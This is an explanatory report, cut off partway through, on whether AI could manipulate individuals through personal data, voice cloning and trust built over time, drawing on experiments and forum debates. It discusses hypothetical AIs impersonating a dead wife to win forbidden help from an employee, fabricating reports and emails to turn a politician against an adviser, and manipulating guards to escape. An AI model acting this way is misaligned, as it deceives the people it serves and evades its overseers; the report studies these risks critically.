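# Manipulation of individuals by a persuasive AI using their personal data and voice: scenarios, evidence and forecasts

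## What it would mean for an AI to manipulate a particular person

Conversational AI systems can change what people think and do. Most research on this concerns large groups, such as voters or shoppers. A narrower question is whether a very capable AI could pick out one person and lead them to a particular belief or action, using their personal data or a voice they trust. Researchers, AI companies and forum writers disagree widely about the answer, partly because they use the word "persuasion" to mean very different things.

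In a hypothetical case, Daniel has an AI assistant with access to his messages and to details of his debts and family. One evening it phones him in a synthetic copy of his sister's voice. It says she has talked to his lender, which will write off half of what he owes if he sends £2,000 that night. Daniel believes he is talking to his sister and sends the money.

Several things could have moved Daniel, and small changes to the story help separate them. A stranger who knew nothing about him could have made the same offer and simply argued well, citing interest rates and the odds of a court judgment and answering every doubt quickly. That kind of influence relies on better argument and would work about as well on anyone with a debt. If the stranger also had Daniel's file, they would know that he had hidden the debt from his wife, that he gave in most easily late at night, and that a letter from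 the lender had frightened him on Tuesday. The argument might be no cleverer, but the stranger would use this knowledge to choose what to say to him and when. In the original story, the caller also posed as Daniel's sister and hardly needed an argument, because he was trusting her rather than judging the offer.

A real attempt could combine all three routes, but evidence about one is of little use for judging the others. For example, an experiment in which a chatbot argues with strangers about policy tests the effect of argument but not of cloned voices, and a study of phone fraud won't show whether a chatbot can change someone's politics.

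### Persuasion, manipulation and impersonation

Persuasion is changing a person's belief, attitude or action by communicating with them, honestly or not, whether or not anyone intends the change. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of AI-driven persuasion, leaves intent out of its definition because AI systems may persuade users of things their designers never had in mind. One of its examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, although Google did not want to convince him of that.

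Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving a person or exploiting a weakness, rather than by giving them reasons they could weigh. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), also treats manipulation as a subset of persuasion. It contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) had already drawn the same distinction, between generative AI that persuades with relevant facts and sound reasoning and generative AI that misrepresents information or takes advantage of cognitive biases.

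Philosophers have had trouble defining manipulation exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews their attempts. Some hold that manipulation bypasses reason, usually because the target doesn't notice it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which deals with manipulative tactics in language models, similarly describes manipulation as often covert. But people do notice guilt trips and nagging. Others define manipulation as trickery that produces a false belief or an unfitting emotion, but a teenager nagging for a phone deceives nobody. Defining it as pressure that stops short of coercion includes nagging but excludes the con artist. In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow counted both deception and playing on a supposed weakness as manipulation, and the definition above follows him. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that this kind of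 definition doesn't explain what the two have in common. For the study of AI this seems tolerable. Deception leaves false statements that someone can look for, while exploiting a weakness may involve only true statements, timed to reach Daniel when he is frightened.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes manipulation along four axes, which are incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The intent behind the call to Daniel may have been that of a criminal who ordered it, or a system trained to collect payments may have learned to make such calls without any human planning them. The call would have deceived him even if the offer had been real and the £2,000 well spent. Akbulut and colleagues call this process harm and distinguish it from a harmful outcome, so a person can be better off after being manipulated.

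Coercion is different from manipulation, though the forum debate often includes it. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *My brush with superhuman persuasion* concludes that the most effective form of persuasion is to blackmail or bribe someone. That may be true, but a threat to tell Daniel's wife about the debt changes what is in his interest rather than how he sees it, and it takes no great skill with words. Counting blackmail and bribery as persuasion makes strong claims about persuasive AI much easier to defend.

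Impersonation is presenting oneself as a specific real person, living or dead, in text, voice or video. It nearly always deceives people about who is speaking, and so is nearly always manipulation, even when everything else the speaker says is true. Calling his sister back would have protected Daniel, whereas checking the statements about the loan would not have, because they could all have been accurate.

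### Superhuman persuasion and superpersuasion

Superhuman persuasion means persuading more effectively than the best human persuaders under the same conditions. Superpersuasion is a much stronger ability, which means getting most people to believe or do things they would otherwise reject. If a firm's best salesperson talks 4 customers in 100 into a bad contract, a chatbot that talks 8 in 100 into it is superhuman by a wide margin, but it falls far short of superpersuasion because 92 still refuse.

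Much of the debate confuses superhuman persuasion with superpersuasion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a company policy on catastrophic risks, reserved its highest persuasion level for a model that could convince "almost anyone" to act on a belief against their natural interest. That is superpersuasion, yet the document called it a "superhuman persuasive threat". (OpenAI has since moved persuasion risks out of the framework, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.) The opposite mistake is as common. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter on AI research, used the headline "Superpersuasion" for an experiment in which AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale. The experiment showed superhuman persuasion in text conversations, but not control over most people.

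*Levels of superpersuasion*, a forum post, offers a finer scale, which runs from subhuman persuasion through the ordinary human, the charismatic leader and a "hypnotic" level to arbitrary control of behaviour. The hypnotic level has two versions. In one, the AI is about as persuasive as the most persuasive people in history, but it works on a great many people at once with a different message for each. In the other, it gets people to do things they would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible. The first version, unlike the second, needs no superhuman skill in any single conversation. OpenAI raised a similar concern that a model could make strong persuasion, which usually takes a lot of human effort, nearly free. A model could also give one man months of attention at little cost.

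*Slightly super persuasion will do*, another forum post, argues that an AI could gain power without reaching the top of any such scale. It points out that Lenin and Napoleon took control of states with human abilities, and predicts that an AI could do the same through well-chosen human proxies. But an AI that can choose its proxies can pass over people who resist, so the argument does not show whether it could persuade a particular unwilling person.

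A superintelligence is an AI that exceeds the best humans, or large groups of them, in nearly all cognitive tasks. This definition doesn't imply that such a system would be capable of superpersuasion, and whether it would be is one of the main points in dispute.

### How researchers measure persuasion

The usual experiment compares people's beliefs before and after a conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100. They then randomly assigned each participant to a text chat with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or an AI that discussed a neutral, non-political topic. Afterwards, the participants rated their agreement again.

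Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference between them comes from the conversations and not from the kind of people in each group. The neutral chat is the control condition, and it catches drift, because people who answer the same question twice often give different answers even when nobody has argued with them. Suppose the AI group rises from 40 to 53 and the control group from 40 to 43. The effect is then

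(53 − 40) − (43 − 40) = 10 percentage points.

In practice, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the difference with a statistical model that also adjusts for each person's starting attitude and for the issue, but the logic is the same. A percentage-point effect here is an average shift on a 0 to 100 scale compared with a control group, not the percentage of people who changed their minds.

The meaning of an effect size depends on what the control group received. In the experiments of Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read information cards that favoured one option, just as the AI did in its conversations, so the effects measure what a conversation adds to slanted written information. Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations with hearing nothing on the subject, so a ten-point effect in their design is not equivalent to a ten-point effect in the other.

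The ratings also don't show how the persuader got its result. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" and count the AI's manipulative cues separately. Claim density, the number of checkable factual claims a persuader makes in a conversation, is another useful count, but false claims raise it as much as true ones.

Some experiments also measure actions. Hackenburg and colleagues let participants donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, and Akbulut and colleagues asked theirs to commit a small amount of money. The stakes are low because it would be unethical to do participants real harm, so no experiment of this kind can test directly whether an AI could get £2,000 out of Daniel.

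An average also doesn't show whose views changed. The invented figures below describe 100 people who all start at 30, on the "disagree" side of the scale, and a control group that stays at 30.

| What happens | Average shift | People who end above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 move up by 10 points | 10 points | 0 |
| 20 move up by 50 points, 80 stay where they were | 10 points | 20 |
| 50 move up by 30 points, 50 move down by 10 | 10 points | 50 |

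In the first row, views shift slightly but nobody changes sides. In the second, most people keep their view and a minority reverses it. In the third, half change sides and the rest become more firmly committed to their original view. It helps to report conversions as well as averages, as Hackenburg and colleagues do. They found that 48% of those who initially opposed a stance supported it after talking to the AI. However, a person who moves from 49 to 51 counts as a convert just like one who moves from 5 to 95.

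No experiment can measure how a conversation affects Daniel himself, because nobody can observe him both with and without it. An experiment can only estimate an average for people who resemble him, and that average can hide large differences between them. If 20 people in 100 are easily swayed and an AI could tell in advance which 20, it would be a powerful tool for anyone free to choose the victim, even if the average effect were modest. It would be far less useful to someone who needs to influence Daniel in particular.

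### What personalisation and voice cloning involve

Personalisation means adapting a message to data about its recipient. Political campaigns call it microtargeting. A language model writes by continuing the text it is given, called the prompt, so it can address Daniel personally without retraining if the prompt contains facts about him. An operator can put them there, or software can fetch them from a database. Many assistants also have a memory, which in its simplest form is a set of notes that the software saves from earlier conversations and adds to later prompts. Data that never reaches the model, such as ten years of Daniel's purchases held by a shop, has no effect on what it writes. A model that starts with no data about Daniel can still adapt to him as he replies.

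To manipulate a particular person, an AI could use their digital footprint, the record they leave in posts, messages, purchases, likes, recordings and chats with AI systems. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) describes a framework by Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who study persuasion in marketing and psychology. They ask where the data comes from, what kind it is, how the message uses it and how the message is delivered. Chat histories are singled out as a source because people often write to a chatbot as they would to a confidant. The framework is useful because a "personalised" message may draw on very little data. One study may supply only a person's age and sex, another the results of a personality test. Kellogg Insight reports that most research so far has aimed messages at a single personality trait, which is far less than Daniel's assistant has on file.

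With enough data, someone could build a simulated person, or digital twin, which is a model that predicts or imitates what a particular individual would say or do. As a commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do* points out, a persuader could then try many arguments on the simulation and keep the ones that work, provided the simulation is faithful.

A voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a specific person, produced from a recording of them. The software has learned from many speakers how text corresponds to sound and how voices differ. From a recording of Daniel's sister, it derives a numerical description of the distinctive features of her speech, such as pitch, timbre and accent. It can then generate sentences she never spoke, with those features. In a live call, speech recognition turns Daniel's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and the cloning software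 converts the reply into speech that sounds like his sister.

A recording gives the system the sister's accent, but not her childhood nickname for Daniel or what she knows about his debts. The system needs other data for those. Much of it may come from her accounts rather than his, so Daniel could be exposed through his family even if he guards his own privacy carefully.

### Where the main views part

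Some expect near-unlimited influence because, as *My brush with superhuman persuasion* suggests, an AI could learn every person's secrets, fears and desires and work out what would make them give in. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* instead emphasizes trust built over time, and predicts that people who have profited from an AI's advice for months will also accept a false and "slightly crazy" claim from it. Others expect much more limited influence. The economist Bryan Caplan, quoted in *Levels of superpersuasion*, maintains that words alone cannot make people do just anything, and Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* argues that people discount and avoid information they dislike. These limits matter less if impersonation is the main danger, since a caller imitating the voice of Daniel's sister can take his money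 without changing any of his opinions.

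## The view that a superintelligence could persuade almost anyone it knows well

The most ambitious claim about persuasive AI is that a superintelligence could get almost anyone to believe or do almost anything once it knew enough about them. Nobody can test this directly, because no AI yet exceeds people in nearly every respect. People who hold this view argue from what gifted human persuaders already achieve and what greater intelligence would add. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, speculated in 2023 that AI might become superhuman at persuasion before it overtook people in many other fields.

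### Social manipulation as a power of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives an influential version of the view in *Superintelligence* (2014). He lists six tasks that would matter to an AI seeking power, including planning, hacking, making money and social manipulation, and says that an AI has a "superpower" if it excels at one of them. Social manipulation includes modelling people's psychology as well as rhetoric, and an AI could use it to recruit human helpers, win over the people guarding it, or steer governments.

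Bostrom argues that an AI good enough at improving AI systems can build any ability it lacks, including empathy and political judgement. He expected readers to doubt that a superintelligence could be so persuasive because they pictured it as a clever nerd who is hopeless with people. Chatbots have since made that picture unlikely. But his argument only explains how a superintelligence would acquire social skill, not how much anyone could do with unlimited social skill.

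Bostrom writes that a superintelligence might be smart compared with us in the way that an average person is smart compared with a beetle or a worm. People can't persuade beetles with words, but they can catch them in traps baited with the right scent, because they know how beetles react and the beetles never find out about traps. So the comparison fits best if persuasion means finding a stimulus that sets off the wanted response. Bostrom seems to have had this partly in mind, since he writes that "human beings are not secure systems" and mentions flashing patterns that could put a guard into a trance. He thought that limiting the AI to typed text would make manipulation slightly harder.

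Bostrom's scenarios require much less than the ability to persuade almost anyone. In one, which he takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI needs a single internet user who can be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled" into mixing the contents of some vials. Bostrom points out that ordinary people show the necessary skill every day. The AI could choose from everyone on the internet, so it could succeed even if Daniel would have hung up. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary for an online reading group, notes that an AI's powers are also relative to those of other agents. An AI that could outwit Daniel on his own might fail if an equally capable AI were advising him.

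### Tegmark's story of the dead wife

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) imagines a superintelligence, Prometheus, that wants help its makers have forbidden their staff to give. It chooses Steve, the employee who seems easiest to manipulate, whose wife has recently died in a traffic accident. It identifies him among the people typing to it partly by matching a few odd spelling mistakes with his writing online. One night, when he is working alone, Prometheus makes his wife appear on the screen and speak to him.

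Prometheus has modelled the face, voice and mannerisms of Steve's late wife on her YouTube videos, and her personality on her posts, the articles she liked, and the books and short stories she wrote. At this stage it has none of her private messages and knows little about the marriage. The simulated wife tells Steve that Prometheus has brought her back with gaps in her memory, which only he can help her fill. The details she mentions come from public sources. She says she recognises the shirt she gave him for his birthday, which appeared in a friend's photo, and was touched by what he said at her memorial service, which someone had put on YouTube. She steers him away from what she doesn't know by crying and by asking how he has been. Prometheus also watches which of her mannerisms he finds familiar, and adjusts her behaviour to match.

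Her requests grow in small steps. Steve types one word to confirm who he is, then turns on a camera, then agrees to tell nobody. By morning he believes she really is his wife. Prometheus doesn't obtain her emails and diaries until the next night, when he brings in her old laptop.

The story depends on four assumptions:

- There is enough data. Steve's wife was a writer who appeared in many videos, and Tegmark makes this one of the reasons why Prometheus picks Steve.
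- The face and voice are good enough, in a live conversation, to convince a husband.
- The target is vulnerable. Steve is grieving and alone, and he wants it to be true.
- Nobody else checks. Steve keeps the secret, and he has no way to call his wife back on another line.

The scenario depends most on Steve having no good way to check whether the wife he is talking to is real. Daniel could have rung his sister, and a mistake about their childhood might have exposed the caller. But Steve has accepted that Prometheus rebuilt his wife from incomplete records, so he takes her mistakes for memory loss, and almost none of them could make him doubt her. Tegmark says the company could have required two people in the room, recorded everything, or allowed only typing. He adds that an AI able to offer people so much of what they crave might still win over a whole group, but he doesn't show how.

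A critical review of *Life 3.0* in New Left Review argues that Tegmark ignores the practical difficulty of building a superintelligence and treats the laws of physics as the only limit. The story has a similar weakness, since Prometheus never misjudges Steve. It plausibly describes how an AI might deceive someone it had chosen because he was grieving and his wife had left so much material online. Most people are not in Steve's position at any given time, although many will be at some point in their lives.

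### Combining the skills of every good persuader

A more general argument doesn't need a bereaved target. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Three AI Pills*, an essay on how far people expect AI to advance, maintains that an AI would beat any human persuader even if it only had the skills of various humans together and could process more information faster. A commenter on the essay gives the argument a fuller form, which runs roughly as follows:

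1. Some salespeople, politicians and cult leaders can win agreement from people who did not expect to give it.
2. None of them works on everyone, but most people are susceptible to one or another of them.
3. A sufficiently advanced AI could have the skills of them all.
4. Therefore it could persuade most people, most of the time.

The argument assumes that the AI can tell which skill to use on whom. As an invented example, suppose ten gifted persuaders could each persuade 20 people in the same group of 100. How many people an AI with all their skills could persuade depends on whether the ten appeal to the same people, and on whether the AI picks the right approach for each person.

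| Whom the ten persuaders can move | AI always picks the best approach | AI picks one approach at random |
|---|---|---|
| All ten move the same 20 people | 20 | 20 |
| Each moves 20 people, independently of the others | 89 | 20 |
| Between them they cover everybody | 100 | 20 |

The 89 comes from 100 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), because a person escapes only if all ten approaches fail. An AI that chooses blindly gains nothing from having every skill. Daniel's file helps the AI choose an approach that suits him, which moves its results from the right-hand column towards the middle one.

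An AI might not have to choose an approach in advance. Mowshowitz expects it to notice every small reaction, including body language, so it could switch if its first approach failed. But the first approach can make the next one less effective. If Daniel has just heard a threat, he will not take a warm offer from the same caller at face value.

People's persuasiveness also depends partly on their circumstances, not just their skill. A cult leader has followers who fill a recruit's days, and Daniel's sister has known him all his life. Mowshowitz replies to the objection that context matters by saying that a capable AI could create a favourable context or acquire a human presence, if necessary by telling a person what to say through an earpiece. That person could meet Daniel face to face but would not necessarily have known him for thirty years. To use someone who had, the AI would first have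 to persuade that person to help.

Combining skills helps most clearly when a job divides into parts. In the discussion of *Slightly super persuasion will do*, one commenter predicts that five slightly above-average people with different skills and complete trust in each other would be formidable. The commenter's example is fame on social media, which few people can achieve alone because it takes both a technical understanding of the ranking algorithm and the social skill to exploit it. An AI with both skills would reach a larger audience, but that is of limited use in persuading a single person.

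The second premise also has a gap, because whether someone can be persuaded depends on the request as well as the persuader. A man who lets a good salesman talk him into a more expensive car may be impossible to persuade when somebody asks him to leave his family. The commenter's examples, who include Hitler and Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, persuaded people to do extraordinary things, but they spoke to many people and kept those who responded. Their success is good evidence that some people will do almost anything for the right leader, but much weaker evidence that a leader could have persuaded any person chosen beforehand to the same degree.

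### Rehearsing on a simulated person

A superintelligence could perhaps choose an approach by rehearsing thousands of conversations with a simulated Daniel, without alerting the real one.

Bostrom describes an AI that learns about people in this way. It creates trillions of simulated human minds, exposes them to various stimuli and studies their reactions. He presents this as a moral danger, because the simulations might be conscious and the AI might destroy them after use. In his example, the AI uses the simulations to learn about human psychology in general. To rehearse a talk with Daniel, an AI would need a simulation that differs from other people in the ways he does, which is more difficult to create.

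A small calculation shows how much depends on accuracy. Suppose that the possible messages to Daniel vary in their true effect, with a standard deviation *s*, and that the simulation's predictions have a correlation *r* with the true effects. If both follow a bell curve, then choosing the message that does best in the simulation improves on an average message by about

gain = *r* × *s* × *m*,

where *m* is the number of standard deviations by which the best of the messages typically beats the average. It is about 3.2 for a thousand messages and 4.9 for a million. Let *s* be 3 points on a 100-point scale. With a perfect simulation, a thousand rehearsals gain almost 10 points. With a correlation of 0.2 they gain about 2 points, and a million rehearsals gain only about 3. Raising the correlation to 0.4 would do more than those extra 999,000 attempts.

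A poor simulation also leads the AI to overestimate its chances. The message that scores highest will often be one that exploits a quirk of the simulation, so it will work far less well in the actual phone call.

If the AI rehearsed a long conversation with Daniel, an early error could make the real conversation diverge from the rehearsed one. The AI could reduce this problem by running new simulations after each thing he said, much as a chess player recalculates after each move, and using his actual replies to correct its model of him.

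Mowshowitz treats doubts about "sufficiently accurate simulations" as one sign that someone underrates intelligence. That may be fair to people who think no mind could ever model another well, but a simulation is also limited by its data. A more intelligent system can infer more from the same messages and purchases, and it might guess from a week of short replies that Daniel was sleeping badly. It cannot recover a conversation with his wife that left no record and is not reflected in anything he later wrote or did. By comparing simulations with the people they imitate, researchers can measure how much of what influences a person leaves a trace.

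### Whether bribery and blackmail count

People who argue about superpersuasion often have different methods in mind, and even those who believe in it do not all mean the same thing. One commenter on *The Three AI Pills* thought for a year and a half that the idea made no sense unless it involved hypnosis or drugs. They had taken the word to mean "normal talking but magically I agree with the AI", and dropped the objection when a friend explained that blackmail, bribery and deception also counted. The commenter who proposed the combined-skills argument replied that talking was exactly what they meant.

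The broad version of the argument is that people give way to money, threats and lies as well as to reasons, so an AI with enough private data could find something that would move almost anyone. For example, it could offer to pay off Daniel's debt or threaten to tell his wife about it.

Deception arguably belongs on the list because it is a form of manipulation, but bribery and blackmail fit less well. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of work on AI persuasion and deception, describes manipulated people as feeling "played". Someone who takes a bribe understands why he acted, and his beliefs may not have changed.

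Which word applies matters for predictions, because the methods have different limits, though it would make little difference to Daniel. Blackmail needs a secret, a believable threat and some reason to think that paying will end it, and a victim can always confess or go to the police. Personal data also makes the greatest difference in blackmail, because an AI without Daniel's file has nothing to threaten him with.

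An AI could persuade people by bribing them, but so could anyone else with money. In 2025 a member of Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, promised to try very hard to settle a bet as "no", then invited other users to talk them into settling it as "yes". Threats of bad ratings failed, as did bribes in the site's currency, which the organiser already had plenty of. About $4,000 in donations to charity and a month of pleading, much of it from one very persistent user, eventually succeeded, while other users lobbied for a "no". The organiser thought that an AI with a few thousand dollars could have done the same, but doubted that this would show much about the AI's powers of persuasion.

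A superintelligence might earn that money itself, and Bostrom expects it to buy influence with its wealth. That makes it easier to believe that it could get almost anyone to do what it wanted, at least for small favours. But it would succeed largely because it was rich and well informed, as some people already are, and that would not support the claim that it could change almost anyone's mind by talking.

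### Whether human skill is close to the limit

Nobody has shown that the best human persuaders are as good as a persuader can be. Mowshowitz accuses sceptics of confusing the claim that an ability has some upper bound with the claim that people are already near it, and he is right that the first doesn't imply the second. Clark reported that AI beat elite debaters, which also suggests that the limit for text conversations is above human skill.

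The limit on persuasion could still lie only a little above the human level. The advantage of greater intelligence depends on the game. A careful child can draw every game of noughts and crosses against a perfect player, while no human can do the same against the best chess programs. The absence of a known limit at the human level doesn't show which game persuasion resembles. Someone who refuses to send money is in a strong position, because refusing takes no skill. Those who expect superpersuasion reply that the AI can use the refusal as one more fact about the person. For example, someone who is sure he can't be persuaded sees no danger in listening, and may listen for a long time.

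Mowshowitz also complains that sceptics set the bar too high when they demand an AI that can persuade everyone at the first attempt using only text. He thinks an AI only needs to do considerably better than any human with similar tools. The combined-skills argument supports superhuman persuasion in this sense fairly well. But he goes much further when he considers whether a superpersuasive AI could get a high-speed railway built from San Francisco to Los Angeles within ten years for under $50 billion. The policy writer Dean Ball had said no. Mowshowitz essentially says yes, although he thinks the AI would take over at least the government of California along the way. To get the railway built by persuasion, the AI would have to win over a long series of particular officials, judges and landowners, including some who would lose by agreeing, and it could not replace the stubborn ones with easier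 targets.

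## The view that long trust, not a single conversation, gives an AI its influence

An AI might be able to influence someone through trust built up over time, without winning an argument. Suppose an assistant has looked after Daniel's money for a year. It spotted a bank charge he had missed, found him a cheaper electricity tariff and told him, correctly, that a letter he was afraid to open was only a reminder. If it then tells him that his sister has been borrowing in his name, he will probably believe it, even if it puts the point clumsily. An experiment in which strangers chat with an AI for ten minutes would miss this kind of influence, because it depends on trust built up beforehand.

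The fullest statement of this view is *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, the forum post that predicts people will accept a "slightly crazy" claim from an AI whose advice has worked well for them. According to the post, people misjudge the danger because they picture a salesman, whose customers have reason to be wary. People with a very good AI adviser would have reason to trust it, and may fall behind their rivals if they don't.

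### How one false claim could pass unnoticed

Trusting a reliable adviser makes sense because checking takes time. Suppose it takes Daniel an hour to check a claim, and he values the hour at £20. If the assistant has made *n* claims and all of them proved true, a simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance that the next one is false at 1/(*n* + 2). Checking is then worthwhile only if a false claim would cost Daniel more than

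£20 × (*n* + 2).

After 20 correct claims, he should check anything that could cost him more than £440. After 300, the threshold is £6,040, so he could reasonably send £2,000 on the assistant's word alone.

Laplace's rule assumes that the next claim is like the earlier ones. An AI that is working against Daniel can be honest 300 times and lie on the 301st, so its record can't tell him whether to trust that claim. Even if the rule's assumption holds, he should still check any claim that could lose him his house. A good record therefore gives an AI more influence over small decisions than large ones, unless Daniel also relies on the AI to check its claims.

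The author expects that people often will. An assistant that summarises Daniel's messages and chooses the news he reads can hide whatever contradicts it. It may not have to lie, since it can highlight the evidence on one side and leave out the rest. If Daniel asks for the case against, it can give him a weak one. Each exchange also teaches the AI more about which kinds of evidence convince him.

*Risks from AI persuasion*, an older forum essay, mentions an evolutionary argument that untrusted parties should have no easy way to manipulate a person, but suggests that time spent with AI companions and assistants could open new ways to do it. People's defences against strangers may not protect them from an assistant they have come to trust.

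### The politician and the longtime adviser

In the forum author's main example, an AI wants a busy politician to believe that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. The politician once dismissed the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. Since then, the politician has listened when the AI disagrees.

The AI makes its accusation in its usual helpful tone, and over the following month other sources back it up. The chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work. A think tank report, which an AI fabricated, has graphs showing that his foreign policy advice was consistently misguided. Constituents send angry emails, some real and some synthetic, about the issue he had said to ignore. When the politician asks for evidence in the adviser's favour, the AI picks the worst arguments available. The politician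 may agonise over the decision, but the author thinks it more likely that they never suspect anything, because the AI has told them many surprising things that were true.

The author expects such an AI to convince most people of claims somewhat outside what they would normally accept, but doesn't expect it to convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3. The prediction assumes that the AI outperforms people at every job that can be done remotely, that it is trying hard to deceive them, and that the world has taken no precautions.

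Unlike Tegmark's Prometheus, this AI can't pick an easier victim, because it needs this politician to turn against this adviser. This makes the story closer to the problem of influencing Daniel in particular. But the AI makes up for the fixed target with its enormous access, which lets it influence the politician's inbox, a think tank and the public. An AI confined to one chat window could do little of this.

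The author answers three objections. One is that governments will adopt AI too slowly for it to reach the people it is trying to influence. The author replies that adoption is well under way, and points to the US defence secretary's announcement in January 2026 that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. A commenter adds a British case, in which police banned Israeli football fans from a match and cited an earlier team visit that an AI had made up. This supports the claim that people let such errors through, but it was a mistake rather than manipulation, and outsiders discovered it.

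Another objection is that people stubbornly resist beliefs they have reason to reject. The reply is that most of the reasons to believe an AI are unrelated to the particular claim. They include its record, its authority, how often it repeats itself, and the agreement of colleagues who also consult it. This is convincing for matters on which the politician has no strong feelings, but less so for the adviser, whom the politician has also trusted for years and who may have a better record than the AI on questions of loyalty.

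The last objection is that somebody will expose the lie. The author doubts that exposure would be enough, and recalls how long tobacco executives said smoking was safe. But those executives profited from what they said, whereas the politician gains nothing by losing a loyal adviser. The author's stronger point is that the adviser's denial would be one argument against many. A rival AI might expose the lie if it had a motive and the opportunity. Even then, the politician might dismiss the episode as an ordinary error or trust the rival instead. The author also expects people who distrust their AIs to work more slowly and lose out to those who don't.

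### Whether a biased AI would be worse than a biased expert

One commenter on the post points out that politicians already depend on technical advisers whose aims differ from their own. These advisers often exaggerate threats in their own field, and some have political biases. They have considerable influence, but the commenter wouldn't call them "extremely persuasive", and democracies have survived them. The commenter expects AI advisers to cause problems of roughly the same size, unless events become so hard to follow that leaders must defer to these AI advisers on nearly everything.

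The author answers that human advisers have done limited damage because each could reach only a few decision-makers, who still did most of the important thinking themselves, including asking what the adviser stood to gain. An AI could advise a whole government at once. It could also act as a leader's executive assistant, summarising the documents and conversations on which the leader would base any doubts about the AI.

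The commenter accepts that people would probably be very tempted to defer to AIs this capable, but says the problem is then the AI's competence rather than its persuasiveness. As this report uses the terms, the AI still persuades the politician, and also manipulates them by deceiving them. But the commenter is right that it doesn't need superhuman persuasion, because a mediocre speaker with the same record and the same control over the politician's information could do as well. Debate experiments would then be a poor guide to when the danger will arrive. It would be more useful to measure how often people act on an AI's advice without consulting anything else.

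The comparison with human experts also suggests a limit to this influence. Ministers often hear from several experts who disagree, and a politician with several independent AIs would be in a similar position. The scenario is much more plausible if one AI, or a group of colluding AIs, supplies nearly all the advice.

### Why slightly superhuman persuasion might be enough

The forum writer who used Lenin and Napoleon to argue that an AI could take power through human proxies was answering a friend who thought that power works somewhat like an efficient market. In the friend's view, software stays vulnerable until somebody fixes it, but people notice strange events and push back, so no new trick works for long. The writer replied that societies have failed to push back during crises, and that an AI could wait years for one, support many proxies and drop those who made no progress.

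In the discussion, one commenter describes a version that relies on attachment. A likeable AI, not necessarily a very clever one, wins the devotion of several talented people. They begin to cooperate because they all trust it, and they may promote its interests without being asked. In a slightly similar real case, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025), users mourning the older model GPT-4o took over a public question session that OpenAI had meant for GPT-5.1. There is no sign that GPT-4o had organised them.

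The commenter doubts that the most useful recruits, such as young security engineers, are easy to win over, because the people they have seen fall in love with chatbots were mostly older, and about four fifths were women. This is one person's impression, but it points to a weakness in the argument, since the people most attached to an AI may have little power to give it.

### Companions, and persuasion that nobody intends

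*Artificial Influence* predicted in 2023 that human-like systems would form lasting relationships with users and so become more persuasive. Its main example was Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot, which people talk to for company, friendship or romance. Xiaoice's designers optimised it for long conversations, and its sessions averaged 23 exchanges, against nine for text conversations between people. In the paper's hypothetical case, a virtual partner asks someone what they thought of a political debate they have just watched, then steers the conversation towards doubts about one candidate. An advertiser would struggle to do that, because people know what advertisers want.

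The paper adds that an AI never tires of anyone and can check in as often as is useful, whereas a doctor may see a patient every few months. The disadvantages it lists include the AI's lack of a body and people's distrust of new technology. Cheap synthetic voices have since made the lack of a body less of a disadvantage, and familiarity may reduce the distrust.

In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), a live interview that October with the economist Tyler Cowen, Altman worried that AI models could "accidentally take over the world". If everyone talks to one model that keeps learning from them, it might subtly convince them of something, although neither it nor its makers meant to. He found this "much scarier" than what he said most thinkers on AI safety fear, which is either bad people using AI or an AI that deliberately takes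 over. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he finds people hard to persuade.

Cowen's experience comes from trying to change minds openly, so it is weak evidence about slow influence that students wouldn't notice. But Altman offered no evidence that such a drift had begun. It would also be a different danger from the one Daniel faces, because accidental influence on everyone isn't aimed at making a particular person do something.

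### How common attachment is, and what causes it

Estimates of how many people use AI for companionship depend heavily on what the survey asks. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that 33% had turned to AI for company, conversation or emotional support in the previous year. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily, and general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT were far more common than dedicated companions. Surveys of American teenagers cited by Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, found that 52% regularly used AI for companionship but 13% used it for emotional support.

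Kirk and colleagues also ran the most informative experiment, in which participants talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder, and randomly assigned people to one of five versions. The warm versions joked, expressed simulated emotion and showed interest in the user, while the cold ones were formal. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones on scales from 0 to 100.

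| Outcome | Effect of warm versions |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
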